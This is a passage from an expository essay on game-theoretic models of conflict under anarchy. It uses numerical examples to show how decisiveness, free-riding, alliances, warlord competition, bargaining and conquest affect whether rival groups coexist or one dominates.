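The smallest share on which a tribe can survive is exactly 1 divided by the largest number of equal rivals, so the two calculations give the same condition. In the example, a tribe needs at least 9.5 percent of the valley at *m* = 0.5, 21 percent at *m* = 0.8 and 34 percent at *m* = 0.9. The weaker tribe actually gets 40, 25 and 13 percent.

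The gap between those figures determines how large a disadvantage the weaker tribe can survive. At *m* = 0.5 it would survive even if its fighting costs were fifty times its rival's. At *m* = 0.8 they can be at most 2.3 times its rival's, and at *m* = 0.9 only 1.2 times. The built-in advantage considered earlier, which gives one side 60 percent of the prize for equal effort, has a similar effect. At *m* = 0.9 it leaves the weaker side with an income of about 2.5.

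The paradox is much stronger in Skaperdas's guns-and-butter model, where a poorer country matches a richer one's army and income as long as it has enough resources. At *m* = 0.5, that means at least a sixth of the combined total. A country with 20 units facing one with 160 has less than that. It puts everything into guns and produces no butter, but still takes 45 percent of what its neighbour produces. A tribe in the valley cannot do this, because it can take its neighbour's land but not its harvest.

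This difference also determines which side suffers from being a poor producer. Garfinkel and Skaperdas report that a party's share of output can be inversely related to its productivity, and Skaperdas and Vaidya find that conflict can reverse the usual link between productivity and pay. Suppose one of the two 90-unit countries gets only half a unit of butter from each unit of resources. It gives up less butter for each gun, so at *m* = 0.5 it builds 40 guns while its neighbour builds 25. It ends up with 50 units of butter and the more productive neighbour with 40.

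In the valley, each tribe keeps its own harvest, so productivity has no effect on either tribe's intensity, and the tribes divide the land equally. At *m* = 0.9, a tribe that produced half as much per unit as its rival would earn 4.5 and fail, while its rival would earn 9.1. If a viability minimum applies, the better producer is the last to fail in the valley but the first to fail in the other model. Whether raiders can carry off output or only occupy land matters as much here as the value of *m*.

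### Groups whose members leave the fighting to others

These calculations treat each tribe as a single decision-maker, but each member may prefer that someone else do the fighting. A member who fights bears the whole burden and shares the gains with everyone, which is the *collective action problem*. In *The stability of anarchy and breakdown of production*, Hausken adds this problem to Hirshleifer's model and gets the opposite result. Groups can stably combine production and fighting even when decisiveness between them is above 1 and each member has strict income requirements.

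A small change to the valley, much simpler than Hausken's model, shows how this could happen. Suppose that each tribe has *n* members who share its land equally, keep what they produce and decide separately how much to fight. If one member raises her own intensity by 1 percent, the tribe's army grows by only 1/*n* percent, but she loses as much production as before. Each member therefore stops at

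$$\frac{f}{1-f} = \frac{1}{n}\cdot\frac{m}{1-m}\,(1-p)$$

At *m* = 0.9, two tribes that act as single decision-makers each spend 82 percent of their resources on fighting and earn 9.1. If each tribe instead has ten members who shirk some of the fighting, it spends 31 percent and earns 34.5. At *m* = 0.96, tribes that act as single decision-makers would starve, but when members of both tribes shirk, each tribe earns 22.7 and survives.

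Free-riding by itself relaxes only the second condition. The limit of *m* = 1 applies at any fighting intensities, as long as each side keeps its own fixed. The limit changes if the tribes choose their intensities again every round. At *m* = 1.5, for example, a leader with 55 percent of the land would move to 57.5 percent if both sides fought with equal intensity. If both sides instead choose again each round, looking only one round ahead, the smaller tribe puts 45 percent of its resources into fighting and the leader 41 percent, and the leader's share falls to 54 percent.

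In the logarithms used earlier, where *x* measures the leader's advantage, the intensities respond to a small lead in such a way that

$$x_{t+1} = \frac{m(2n+m)}{2n+m+2mn}\;x_t$$

The lead shrinks if this fraction is below 1, which happens when $m^2 < m + 2n$. The limit is *m* = 2 for single-minded tribes and *m* = 5 for tribes of ten free-riding members. At *m* = 3, a lead of 55 percent grows to 56.8 percent in one round between single-minded tribes, but shrinks to 54.2 percent between tribes of ten. So the limit of *m* = 1 depends partly on assuming that contenders settle on a long-term intensity. Without that assumption, free-riding raises the limit further.

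In Hausken's model, the balance gets gradually easier to upset, with no sharp breaking point, as decisiveness between groups rises, as fighting costs more, and as groups differ more in how efficiently they fight. It is also easier to upset when groups are equal in size. Fewer groups can coexist when decisiveness is higher, as in the valley. More can coexist in his model when fighting costs more, whereas in the valley a cost that applies equally to everyone cancels out and does not affect the number of survivors.

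The simplified valley leaves out conflict inside the tribe. In Hausken's comparison of production and rent-seeking models, members also fight one another over their group's winnings, which uses up some of the resources they save by neglecting the common war. Garfinkel and Skaperdas conclude from models with both kinds of conflict that overall conflict still tends to be less severe when individuals form groups than when they compete alone.

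Groups can also alter the paradox of power. *The paradox and non-paradox of power for groups* (Hausken 2012) models people with high or low fighting effort who sort themselves into groups. The paradox can arise when all the strong people are in a small group and all the weak people are in a large one. This happens only if fighting is highly decisive within the small group, much less decisive within the large one, and within a certain range of decisiveness between the two groups.

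Free-riding therefore protects anarchy less when a group has more control over its members. A chief who can conscript soldiers and collect taxes makes a tribe behave more like a single decision-maker, with the higher fighting intensity and lower income that Hirshleifer's original conditions imply.

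## Scale, groups and the rise of a ruler

A chief who can conscript soldiers is already something like a ruler, and rule by one actor is one way for anarchy to end. Anarchy can also end when contenders stop holding resources, which returns them to amorphy, or when they agree on common rules and enforce them together. Hirshleifer classes dominance among animals, like territoriality, as a spontaneous order. His two conditions give some idea of how anarchy will break down. If fighting is too decisive, one winner remains, whereas contenders who lack the means to defend resources may stop trying to hold them.

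### When there is nothing worth defending

*Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Boyce and Bruner, 2009) models people who can consume their resources directly, as foragers do, or use them to plant corn. A unit consumed directly is worth 1, and a unit planted yields *A*. Foragers eat food as they find it, which makes it hard to steal, but farmers store their corn in granaries, where thieves can reach it. If *A* is below 1, nobody plants or needs guns. Once *A* rises above 1, people begin to plant, arm and steal at the same time.

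A fall in *A* would reverse the process. If the climate changed so much that corn was no longer worth planting, farmers would return to foraging and abandon the fields they had fought over.

The tribes in the valley might want to return to amorphy, roaming without defending any land, even if their land stayed fertile. Ten tribes at *m* = 0.5 spend 47 percent of their resources on fighting, so each earns only 53 percent of what its land could produce. If roaming yielded more than that, all ten would be better off. But a tribe that fenced off a good field while the others roamed would do better still, and its neighbours would then have to arm as well. Amorphy is more likely to last where fencing is impractical, as in open-sea fishing.

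### Larger armies and mergers

The decisiveness parameter *m* also measures economies of scale in fighting. Doubling an army multiplies its weight in the ratio formula by $2^m$, so a force twice as large is more than twice as effective only if *m* is above 1.

Suppose three equal rivals each have an army of size 1, and two of them merge their forces. Before the merger, the two together held 67 percent of the prize. Afterwards they win

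$$\frac{2^m}{2^m+1}$$

which is 59 percent when *m* = 0.5, 67 percent when *m* = 1 and 74 percent when *m* = 1.5. Below *m* = 1 they lose by merging. A commander who could send the two halves out as separate armies would avoid this loss, so the calculation best fits troops who have to share one front or one supply line.

If both sides in the valley keep fighting with equal intensity at a decisiveness of *m* = 1.5, the merged tribe's share of the land rises from 74 percent to 83, 91 and 97 percent over the next three rounds. Three equal tribes could have stayed level at this decisiveness until an accident gave one a lead, but two tribes can create that lead deliberately by merging. At *m* = 0.5, the merged tribe's share falls from 59 percent to 54 and then 52, approaching half the valley for the two partners to share.

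So far the merged side has fought as hard as before. But the partners no longer need to arm against each other, and the saving may be worth more to them than the land. In the one-shot guns-and-butter model, suppose that three countries have 90 units of resources each and that two merge into a country with 180. Each of the three originally has an income of $r/(1+2m)$, where *r* is its resources. After the merger, the large country and the outsider build equal numbers of guns and divide the butter equally. Each partner gets half of the merged country's butter, which is

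$$\frac{3r}{4(1+m)}$$

The table gives everyone's income in units of butter.

| Decisiveness | Each country before | Each partner after | Outsider after |
|---|---|---|---|
| *m* = 0.25 | 60 | 54 | 108 |
| *m* = 0.5 | 45 | 45 | 90 |
| *m* = 1 | 30 | 33.8 | 67.5 |
| *m* = 1.5 | 22.5 | 27 | 54 |

The partners gain when *m* is above 0.5, so a merger can benefit them well before there are any economies of scale. But the outsider gets twice as much as either partner. Every country would therefore rather stay out while the other two merge, which may prevent mergers that would benefit all three.

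Merging leaves the partners worse off in the valley, where a head start fades and two rivals end up with equal land. Two of three tribes together earn $2R(1-m)/(3-m)$ before merging and $R(1-m)/(2-m)$ afterwards, which is less for every *m* below 1. With 100 units of resources and *m* = 0.5, the pair's income falls from 40 to 33.3, while the outsider's rises from 20 to 33.3.

Two tribes might still merge to survive. At *m* = 0.9, each of three tribes earns 4.76, just under the minimum of 5, whereas a merged tribe would earn 9.1. Merging works if the minimum consists mostly of fixed costs that the partners can share, such as a fortress or a court. If it consists of food, merging doesn't help, because each half of the new tribe would have only 4.55.

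### Shirking and quarrels inside the group

Garfinkel's *Stable alliance formation in distributional conflict* drops the earlier assumptions that partners act as one and share everything equally. In her model, identical people form groups that fight over a resource, and the winning group takes all of it. She uses the ratio formula with an exponent of 1 and adds up the efforts of a group's members, so large groups have no special advantage in fighting. Each member decides how much to fight and bears the burden alone.

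The winners then use the resource to produce something together, but nobody can enforce a promise about how to share the output. Each winner must therefore divide her time between producing and securing her share. In a winning group of *n* people, each spends the fraction $(n-1)/n$ of her time securing her share. If the resource is worth *X*, she receives $X/n^2$, before subtracting what she spent on the earlier fight. A pair wastes half its time this way, and a group of ten wastes nine-tenths.

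With six people and a resource worth 36, Garfinkel's equations give the following results.

| Grouping | Total effort in the fight between groups | Winners' time spent on guarding (percent) | Expected gain per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six individuals | 30 | 0 | 1 |
| Three pairs | 6 | 50 | 2 |
| Two groups of three | 2 | 67 | 1.67 |
| One group of six | 0 | 83 | 1 |

When fighters form pairs, total fighting effort falls from 30 to 6, mostly because of free riding. Each member stands to gain less from victory than a lone fighter would, and hopes that the other will do the work. A single group of six has no outsiders to fight, but its members lose as much fighting one another over the product as they lost when they fought alone.

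The result is different when few people compete. If two of three competitors form a pair, the pair wins only one time in five, because each member makes little effort when fighting for a quarter of the resource. Each member can expect 3 percent of the resource's value, compared with 11 percent if all three fight alone, and the outsider can expect 64 percent. Garfinkel finds that groups of more than one person become stable only when the population is large enough. Several arrangements can then be stable, and people gain most overall when they form many small groups.

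Garfinkel also compares her results with two other studies. In a 1998 model with three contenders, Skaperdas found that an alliance between two of them is stable only if the exponent is above 1. That model fixes each contender's strength in advance, so allies cannot save resources by arming less. Baik and Lee (2001) tend to predict a single alliance, and Garfinkel attributes much of the difference to their assumption that members commit in advance to a rule for dividing the prize. A group that can enforce such a rule can therefore grow much larger before its quarrels cancel the benefit, and a leader who can punish members is an obvious way to enforce it.

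### Armed groups in a power vacuum

Whether people choose such a leader or have one forced on them is an old question. In *A theory of leadership in human cooperative groups*, Hooper, Kaplan and Boone (2010) distinguish two types of models of how social hierarchy arises. One type, which they call conflict models, equates hierarchy with coercion and exploitation. Economists who study warlords mostly work in this tradition.

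Skaperdas (2007) argues in *An economic approach to analyzing civil wars* that armed groups tend to form where a state has lost effective control. Distance and terrain can weaken that control. Troops move slowly up the Congo River, and the Russian tsars controlled Chechnya only after cutting down the beech forests that hid its guerrillas. New states often lack working courts for years, and occupying armies sometimes destroy a government without replacing it outside the cities. People who cannot rely on the police turn to their ethnic group or to local protection gangs, which can later become mafias or guerrilla forces.

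Groups in this position cannot just agree to disarm, because an agreement to limit warriors would need warriors to enforce it. Skaperdas emphasises that the severity of the resulting conflict depends on how hierarchical the groups are and how much easily captured wealth, such as oil or drug money, is available. This fits the earlier calculation for the valley, where tribes whose members shirk devote far less to fighting than tribes that act as single decision-makers.

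Skaperdas's *Warlord Competition* starts with groups that already have leaders and examines how much is lost to their rivalry. Each producer makes one unit of output and gives a fixed share of it to the warlords in return for protection from bandits. The warlords hire warriors from the same population and divide the takings in proportion to the number of warriors each has. People choose between producing and fighting, so a warrior must earn as much as a producer keeps.

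Suppose there are 100 people and the warlords take half of what producers make. The table gives the outcome when every warlord can attack every other. Skaperdas's formulas cover two or more warlords, but they extend easily to a single ruler, since he would need no warriors against rivals.

| Number of warlords | Producers (equal to total output) | Warriors | Combined profit of the warlords |
|---|---|---|---|
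| 1 | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| 2 | 66.7 | 33.3 | 16.7 |
| 5 | 55.6 | 44.4 | 5.6 |
| 10 | 52.6 | 47.4 | 2.6 |

Competition among ordinary firms usually benefits their customers, but competition among warlords moves people out of production. If ten warlords can also fight over oil worth 20 units, the number of producers falls from 53 to 34, and the territory's total income, including the oil, rises by only 1 unit. When the oil is worth more than about 56 units, everyone becomes a warrior.

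How much additional warlords reduce production depends on their reach. Skaperdas also considers warlords who are spaced around a circle and can attack only their two neighbours. They spend half of their takings on warriors whether there are three of them or thirty, so with the same numbers as in the table, 67 people remain producers. Mountains and bad roads therefore weaken the case for uniting a territory under one ruler, although they may have helped to create the power vacuum.

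In every row of the table, each producer keeps 0.5 and each warrior earns 0.5, so neither gains when the number of warlords falls. The last remaining warlord takes all the extra output from unification, because Skaperdas holds the warlords' share fixed. Producers could gain from having fewer warlords if the victor lowered his demands, but he has no reason to do so in the model.

Konrad and Skaperdas reach a bleaker conclusion by treating protection as a market. Collective protection can save resources because people no longer have to guard their property individually. Self-government is best for the population but has trouble surviving. Usually, competing lords emerge and use up all the savings in their rivalry, an outcome Konrad and Skaperdas call a "tragedy of coercion". Ordinary people can end up no better off than they were without a state, and sometimes worse off.

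### Whether one ruler can last

A ruler who has defeated his rivals still has to deter rebels. *Decisiveness and the Viability of the State*, by Grossman, Kim and Mendoza, is about the connection between decisiveness and a state's survival. The ratio formula alone shows why the two are connected, if it gives each side's chance of winning rather than its share.

Suppose control of the state is worth 100 to a rebel, and the ruler has an army of 100. If *m* = 1, a rebel army of size 1 has about a 1 percent chance of winning, which is worth slightly less than the army costs. Larger rebellions lose money too, so the ruler is safe. If *m* = 0.5, the same small army has a 9 percent chance, which is worth about nine times what the army costs. The rebel's best choice is an army of about 9, which wins 23 percent of the time.

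When *m* is below 1, a larger royal army would reduce these chances but could never remove the incentive to rebel, because the first small amount of effort against any army gains more than it costs. A ruler can deter everyone only if *m* is at least 1. At *m* = 2 he needs an army of only 50, because the rebel's best response would be to match it and break even.

Low decisiveness therefore helps rivals coexist but makes it harder for anyone to rule them securely. High decisiveness protects a ruler from small uprisings but does little against an enemy with a stronger army. At *m* = 2, an invader with twice the ruler's force wins 80 percent of the time. The calculation assumes that the ruler's own soldiers stay loyal, and their loyalty is often the weakest point of a real government.

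### Who keeps the gain from peace

In the valley, ten tribes at *m* = 0.5 each hold 10 units of resources and earn 5.26 under anarchy. If a ruler ended all the fighting, each tribe could produce 10 and would be better off as long as he took less than 47 percent in taxes. In general, subjects gain from having a ruler if the tax rate is below the fighting intensity they would otherwise choose. This limit is higher when fighting is more decisive. For ten tribes it is 23 percent at *m* = 0.25 and 89 percent at *m* = 0.9.

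The argument for a single ruler therefore shows only that total output rises, and leaves open whether anyone except the ruler benefits. In Boyce and Bruner's model, a king can eliminate conflict completely if secure property is valuable enough, and he pays for protection with a tax on what people own. But a king strong enough to protect property is also strong enough to take it, and he has an incentive to keep the whole surplus. Boyce and Bruner also find that output is lost under a tax on endowments, the common medieval arrangement, because a despotic king cannot take the surplus and still leave people a reason to create it.

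Their historical example is Norman England. William the Conqueror declared all the land his own, and when he needed money he took back estates he had granted and sold them to the highest bidder. In 1203 King John taxed the barons one-seventh of the value of their holdings to pay his war debts, and in 1209 he confiscated the Church's lands. About 2,000 nobles and knights marched on London in 1215 and forced him to accept the Magna Carta, which required a council's consent to new taxes and forbade him to seize property without due process.

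A king who eliminates all conflict is an idealisation. *An Economic Theory of the Evolution of Governance* argues that deliberately designed rules give people an incentive to find and exploit whatever the rules fail to control. A real ruler would have to spend part of his tax revenue on catching evaders, and his subjects would spend some of their own resources on evading him.

### An agreement among equals

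Subjects who fear a king might try to provide security themselves. Boyce and Bruner find that if people decide at the same time how much to put into farming, guns and common security, they put nothing into common security. Guns and common security both help a person keep her own corn, but guns also help her take other people's. Common security makes theirs harder to steal, and what she contributes to it comes only from her own resources.

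The result changes if people can commit to contributing to security before they decide about guns. Each then knows that better protection will lead everyone to arm less afterwards, and this outweighs the temptation to let others contribute. James Buchanan had similarly distinguished choosing rules from choosing how to act under them. Econlib's *Beyond Pragmatism* contains his argument that recognising this distinction is a necessary first step out of the Hobbesian jungle, the war of all against all that Thomas Hobbes described. Boyce and Bruner's result holds only if the commitment is credible, which they assume.

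Even with credible commitments, protection under such a social contract can remain imperfect because some free riding persists. For the contract to provide security, farming must be at least as productive as it would need to be under a king, and the required productivity rises with population. When farming is productive enough for the size of the population, people are better off under the contract than under an autocrat. Kings have the advantage where the population is large and there is little to protect.

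Farmers around Valencia in medieval Spain managed such an arrangement for irrigation water. Each farmer could begin watering only when the one before him had finished, so he had a reason to watch his neighbour, and a council of all the farmers could punish anyone accused of wasting water. The more than one hundred owners of the Slaughter oil field in Texas, discovered in 1936, found a more expensive solution. They failed to agree on managing the field as a whole, but they formed 28 smaller units. By 1975 they had drilled 427 wells along the boundaries and injected water to stop oil from moving between units. The wells cost 156 million dollars, which Boyce and Bruner estimate was less than 3 percent of what the field earned its owners.

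Modern governments combine a ruler with limits of this kind. Skaperdas describes checks and balances, wider representation and bureaucracy as partial restraints on self-interest. He considers them highly imperfect but better than the usual alternative of autocratic, amateurish and corrupt rule.

The California gold rush, one of Hirshleifer's examples of anarchy, shows how an agreement among equals can fail as the group grows. Between 5,000 and 10,000 miners had reached the Sierra by the end of 1848. They met to set the size of claims, usually by majority vote, and helped one another drive jumpers off any claim its owner was still working. Another 40,000 people arrived in 1849, and by the end of 1852 California's population had grown by 150,000. Boyce and Bruner explain that miners increasingly left protecting claims to others as their numbers grew, and the system collapsed. The state's courts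 later gave jumpers' claims the same standing as those of the first owners.

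## Models with other assumptions: coalitions, bargaining and conquest

The valley example assumes that the ratio between the armies determines who holds the land, that each tribe fights only for itself and in every round, and that a tribe's way of life never changes. Other theorists have dropped each of these assumptions. Some changes make a balance easier to keep, and others make it fail even when *m* is low.

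### When the gap between armies decides

In 1989 Hirshleifer compared the ratio form with a *difference form*, in which the outcome depends on how much more effort one side makes than the other. In its usual version, the first side's share is

$$p_1 = \frac{1}{1+e^{k(F_2-F_1)}}$$

where *k* measures how much each extra unit of effort counts. Under the ratio form with *m* = 1, an army of 2 facing an army of 1 wins 67 percent of the prize, but an army of 102 facing 101 wins only 50.2 percent. Under the difference form with *k* = 0.1, both armies win 52.5 percent, because each is larger by one unit. Garfinkel and Skaperdas explain that luck which adds to each side's weapons or subtracts from them, instead of multiplying them as in Jia's derivation, can produce the difference form.

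Under the difference form, an unarmed side no longer loses everything to an opponent with a single gun. In the guns-and-butter model with *k* = 1/60, a country with no guns keeps 38 percent of the butter when it faces 30 guns. Two equal countries with 90 units each build 90 − 1/*k* guns in equilibrium, which is 30 guns at *k* = 1/60, the same number as in the earlier example with *m* = 0.5. If *k* is below 1/90, neither country builds guns, and each keeps 90 units of butter.

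If one country can build guns with fewer resources, it may arm while the other submits. At *k* = 1/100, neither of two equal countries would arm. But if the first country can build guns for half a unit each, it builds about 66 of them. The second still builds none, because it would give up more butter to build a gun than the gun would win back. The first country ends up with 97 units of butter and the second with 50. At *k* = 1/60, the second country also arms and ends up with only 30. Christian Ewerhart's *A typology of military conflict based on the Hirshleifer contest* classifies military conflicts using the difference form.

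Economists use the difference form less often than the ratio form because, as Garfinkel and Skaperdas explain, it leaves several standard models, including the contest for a fixed prize, with no equilibrium in which each side makes one definite choice. Suppose the prize is worth 100, *k* = 0.1 and each gun costs 1. If the sides are level, one more gun is worth about 2.5, so each side gains by arming until it leads by about 21 guns. If they take turns responding, their arsenals climb from 21 to 41, 62 and 83 guns. The next step would cost more than the prize is worth, so one side gives up arming. The other then cuts back to 21 guns, which gives the first a reason to arm again.

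In the valley, the difference form changes the condition for stability. If both tribes fight with the same intensity *f*, a small lead shrinks only when

$$k f R < 2$$

where *R* is the total amount of land. With *k* = 0.05 and 100 units of land, the limit is an intensity of 40 percent. Tribes that each spend a third of their resources on fighting drift back to equality. If both spend half, the leader ends up with about 86 percent of the land, and the loser keeps the other 14 percent. Under the ratio form with *m* above 1 it would keep almost nothing.

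The technology of fighting therefore no longer determines by itself whether a border is stable. A border that is stable when the tribes arm lightly becomes unstable when they arm heavily, and a richer valley is less stable because the same intensity produces bigger armies. With *k* = 0.05, neither tribe gains by being the first to arm if the valley has fewer than 80 units of land. In a valley of 100, each tribe gains by spending more than its rival at every level up to the 40 percent limit, so both choose to exceed it. Under the ratio form, richer land instead let more rivals survive.

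Battles also sometimes end without a winner. Garfinkel and Skaperdas describe a formula by Pavlo Blavatskyy that allows for draws, which become rarer as the armies grow. If a draw leaves each field with its current owner, draws slow the border's movement without changing its direction. At *m* = 1.5, for example, a small lead grows by half in each round without draws, but by only a third when a third of the clashes are draws.

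Both formulas also limit how a leader's effort can affect its rival. In the ratio form with *m* = 1, if the leader's army grows from 2 to 3, a rival with an army of 1 gains about 16 percent less from a small increase in effort than before. Sorokin and Matros (2026), in *Suppression and Empowerment in Contests*, call this effect suppression and show that the ratio form produces it for any exponent. In difference-form contests with the usual kinds of luck, it appears when the sides are nearly level and when they are far apart.

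Sorokin and Matros propose a formula that also permits *empowerment*, where the leader's effort makes the trailing side's effort more effective. They use research as an example. If strong patents protect a leading firm's discoveries, its extra spending makes its competitor's research less useful. But if discoveries leak through imitation and staff who change jobs, the competitor can build on them. Rivals who copy one another's weapons may be in a similar position, which would help a balance last. However, Sorokin and Matros stress that their model is static, so it does not follow a lead from one round to the next.

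### Allies against the strongest

Permanent mergers can speed the move to dominance, but temporary alliances can prevent it. Niou and Ordeshook (1990), in *Stability in Anarchic International Systems*, asked whether competition among self-interested states can keep all of them sovereign when nobody enforces their agreements. In their model, every state wants as much as possible of an infinitely divisible resource, which also lets it overcome its enemies.

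An example with three states shows how alliances can protect the weak. Suppose that A has 45 units of resources, B has 35 and C has 20. Everyone else may join the defence, so an attack succeeds for certain if the attackers hold more than half of all resources, and fails otherwise. No state can succeed alone, but any two can destroy the third.

If A and B plan to divide C's 20 units, B must keep A from getting more than 50 in total, since A could then conquer B by itself. A can therefore gain at most 5 units, and B gets the other 15. C can stop the attack by handing A 5 units, which is as much as A could have won in the war. The three then have 50, 35 and 15.

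After that, B and C together hold exactly half, which is too little to defeat A, so any successful attack would need A's help. But A's partner would again refuse to let A take land, so A would gain nothing by joining, and all three survive. If B and C had threatened A first, A could have saved itself by giving B 15 units, so the order of the threats affects who ends up largest.

This protection depends on exact calculation. If A's resources grew by 3 percent while the others grew by 2 percent, A would hold slightly more than half and could conquer everyone. Real states also cannot be certain who will win and cannot hand over precise amounts of power. Niou and Ordeshook conclude only that anarchy yields stability in at least one world, "albeit an abstract one".

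Alliances can help even under the ratio form. Suppose the same three states fight over land as the tribes do, with equal intensities and *m* = 1.5. If each fights separately, A's share rises from 45 to 50 percent in one round, but if B and C combine their armies against A, it falls to 43 percent. If B and C divide their winnings in proportion to their original holdings, A and B each have 39 percent after two rounds. If the alliance continues, B becomes the new threat, and C must change sides.

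Combining armies makes them stronger only when *m* is above 1, so coalitions can do the most for stability where Hirshleifer's first condition fails. They still have to form early enough, switch sides when needed and keep their members from shirking.

### Settling without a fight

Hirshleifer's contenders fight in every round, but many real rivals arm and then reach an agreement. Skaperdas describes two countries that first choose how many guns to build and then negotiate over the butter. If the talks fail, they fight, and the winner takes everything.

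War usually destroys some of what the two sides are fighting over. In the guns-and-butter example with *m* = 0.5, each country builds 30 guns and the two produce 120 units of butter. If war would destroy a quarter of the butter, each country can expect 45 units from fighting, half of the remaining 90. An equal settlement gives each country 60, but any division that gives both more than 45 is better for them than war.

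Risk aversion favours settlement even when war destroys nothing. Suppose a country values butter at the square root of the amount it gets, so that each extra unit matters less than the one before. It would then accept as little as 30 units, a quarter of the total, to avoid a war that gave it an even chance of winning all 120.

A third reason is that a victor that takes a whole territory may have too few workers for it, while refugees crowd the loser's remaining land. For example, suppose each country has 36 workers, the disputed territory is 100 units of land, and output is the square root of the product of land and workers. An even chance of winning all the land gives an expected output of 30, since the winner produces 60 and the loser nothing. If the countries divide the land equally, each produces about 42.

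Countries that settle still need guns, because what a country could win in a war determines the least it will accept. Garfinkel and Skaperdas show that if the countries divide the butter according to their chances of winning, they build exactly as many guns as if they expected to fight. They gain from settling only by avoiding the destruction of war.

A different rule for dividing the butter can also reduce arming. Under this rule, each country receives what it could expect from war plus half of the butter saved by avoiding war, so guns affect only the first part. If war would destroy a quarter of the butter, each country builds about 25 guns and has about 65 units of butter, compared with 30 guns and 60 units under the earlier rule. If war would destroy three-quarters, each builds 10 guns and has 80 units. The more destructive war would be, the fewer guns the countries build under this rule.

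Settlement can still fail when the two sides disagree about their chances. If each believes it would win 70 percent of the time, and war would destroy a quarter of the butter, each demands at least 52.5 percent of the original amount. The demands total at least 105 percent, so no division satisfies both sides. Optimism on both sides can therefore lead to war even if neither hates the other or miscalculates the costs.

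### Why patience can lead to war

Garfinkel and Skaperdas argue that a country that cares enough about the future may choose war, even when it understands the situation perfectly and would do better this year by settling. A settlement divides this year's consumer goods, and both countries must arm again next year, but a victory can weaken the loser for good and save the winner the cost of guarding against it.

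If the same two countries settle according to their chances of winning, each gets 60 units of butter in every round. Suppose instead that they fight, and the war destroys a quarter of this round's butter and, permanently, a quarter of their resources. The winner then controls 135 of the original 180 units in every later round and needs no guns. Each side can expect 45 units of butter from war in the first round, 15 fewer than from settling, and 67.5 in every later round, 7.5 more than from settling. The expected gain covers the loss after two later rounds, and from the third onward war has the higher expected total.

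Decisiveness matters here too, because it determines how much the countries spend on guns while they remain at peace. At *m* = 1, each country gets only 45 per round from a settlement, and war pays for itself after one later round. At *m* = 0.25, each gets 72 per round from a settlement, which is more than war could ever bring. In general, a sufficiently patient country prefers war if the fraction of resources that survives it is greater than

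$$\frac{1}{1+m}$$

Although the valley's border is stable at *m* = 0.5, either side may still gamble on a single war to get rid of its rival. This route to dominance is different from the growing lead in the valley. The gamble is possible only if a single war can permanently disable the loser, which is less likely if the loser can retreat behind mountains or find allies. If war would destroy more than a third of the resources, a country at *m* = 0.5 would prefer to settle, no matter how patient it was.

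The countries could avoid the war if each could promise to disarm for good, but under anarchy neither can rely on such a promise.

### The guns that keep the peace

Fearon's *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* (2018) combines these ideas in a model of two states that choose in each period how much to arm and whether to attack. Arms deter attack and can be used to take territory, but they also affect how the states resolve other disputes. Both states would benefit from limiting their arms, but they can do so only as long as each still prefers peace to attacking, a condition Fearon calls the war constraint.

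This constraint can rule out both too few guns and too many, as an example shows. Suppose two countries have 90 units each, *m* is 0.5, and they agree to hold a certain number of guns. A country that breaks the agreement can put all 90 units into guns for one round and attack before the other can respond. The winner rules both countries from then on without needing guns, but war has reduced their combined resources from 180 to 105. The loser gets nothing. The table gives each country's long-run income per round if it keeps the peace, and its expected income if it attacks.

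| Guns each country holds | Income from peace | Expected income from attacking |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88 | 91.4 |
| 10 | 80 | 78.8 |
| 20 | 70 | 71.4 |
| 30 | 60 | 66.6 |

Peace holds if each country has between 5 and 16 guns. With fewer, a surprise attack is too likely to succeed. With more, an attack is less likely to succeed, but maintaining the guns takes so many resources that attacking is still worthwhile. If war left more than about 107 units, no agreed number of guns would keep the peace.

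Fearon identifies a feedback loop in the second problem. A state that arms to deter its neighbour has less left to enjoy, so it values the existing arrangement less and has more reason to attack. The neighbour must then arm more. Most theories of the *security dilemma*, in which one state's attempts to protect itself frighten another, attribute wasteful arming to uncertainty, because states that are content with their borders cannot tell whether others are. In Fearon's model, the cost of deterrence itself causes the waste.

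Arming is also expensive in reality. Coe and Dalton (2023) estimate that from 1960 to 2008 it cost humanity at least three times as much as war did. Wars do great damage but are rare, whereas almost every state pays for armed forces almost all the time. Military budgets are available for most countries and years, but the full cost of a war is much harder to measure, so the estimate for war is less certain.

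World military spending is now a little over 2 percent of world output. For rivals to spend so little, the valley's formula would require *m* to be between about 0.02 and 0.04, and doubling an army would then bring almost nothing. More plausibly, settlement, distance and the destructiveness of modern weapons hold spending down, and the simple valley includes none of these.

### Societies that conquer one another

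The tribes in the valley differ in how much they fight, but their way of life never changes. Levine and Modica (2012), in *Conflict and the Evolution of Societies*, ask which kinds of society survive if conquest can replace one set of customs with another.

Their model has many identical plots of land, each with the same number of people. People care only about what happens on their own plot during their own lives. They try different behaviors until they reach a Nash equilibrium, and if nothing has changed for long enough, they keep to it. Plots affect one another only through conflict. In each period at most one plot can be disrupted, and its people may then adopt the conqueror's customs or fall into disorder.

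A society's chance of disrupting others or resisting disruption depends on its *free resources*, the output left after it has fed its people, rewarded them for producing and met other claims, such as those of its elite. If *Y*(*z*) is the output of *z* people and *B* is what one person needs to live, free resources in the simplest case are

$$Y(z) - zB$$

For instance, let output be 20 times the square root of the population, and let each person need 1 unit. A population of 400 produces 400 units and eats all of them, so it has nothing left to fight with. A population of 25 produces 100 units and has 75 to spare. A population of 100 produces 200 units and has 100 to spare, which is the most any population can have. Conquest therefore favours a population of intermediate size over both the largest population and the one with the richest people.

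In Hirshleifer's model, a tribe near the viability minimum can still field an army. In Levine and Modica's model, a society can fight only with the resources left over after subsistence, so one near the minimum is already too weak to defend itself.

Levine and Modica find that over the long run the strongest society will be in place most of the time if it meets two further conditions. Its customs must be a Nash equilibrium, because otherwise its own members will abandon them, however powerful the society is. It must also try to expand, because otherwise it will not retake land that it loses. A society that never tries to expand, and that has ten plots and a 1 percent chance of losing one in each period, will have lost all of them after about 1,000 periods. An expansionary society usually recovers a lost plot before it loses another.

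Levine and Modica's model leads to one dominant society rather than several because they assume that a tiny invader has a negligible chance of success, while an invader about the same size as its opponent has an appreciable one. Societies of similar size therefore keep taking land from each other, and no division between them lasts. Once one of them holds nearly all the land, its enemies are tiny and can bring it down only through several unlikely victories in quick succession.

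Suppose each such victory has a 1 in 100 chance, and it takes three in a row to bring down the strongest society but only two to bring down a weaker one. The chances are then one in a million for the strongest society and one in ten thousand for the weaker one. Once in control, the strongest society lasts about a hundred times longer, so it will probably be in control at any randomly chosen time. It can still fall, and Levine and Modica expect the disruption to come often from aggressive groups without durable institutions of their own, such as barbarian hordes.

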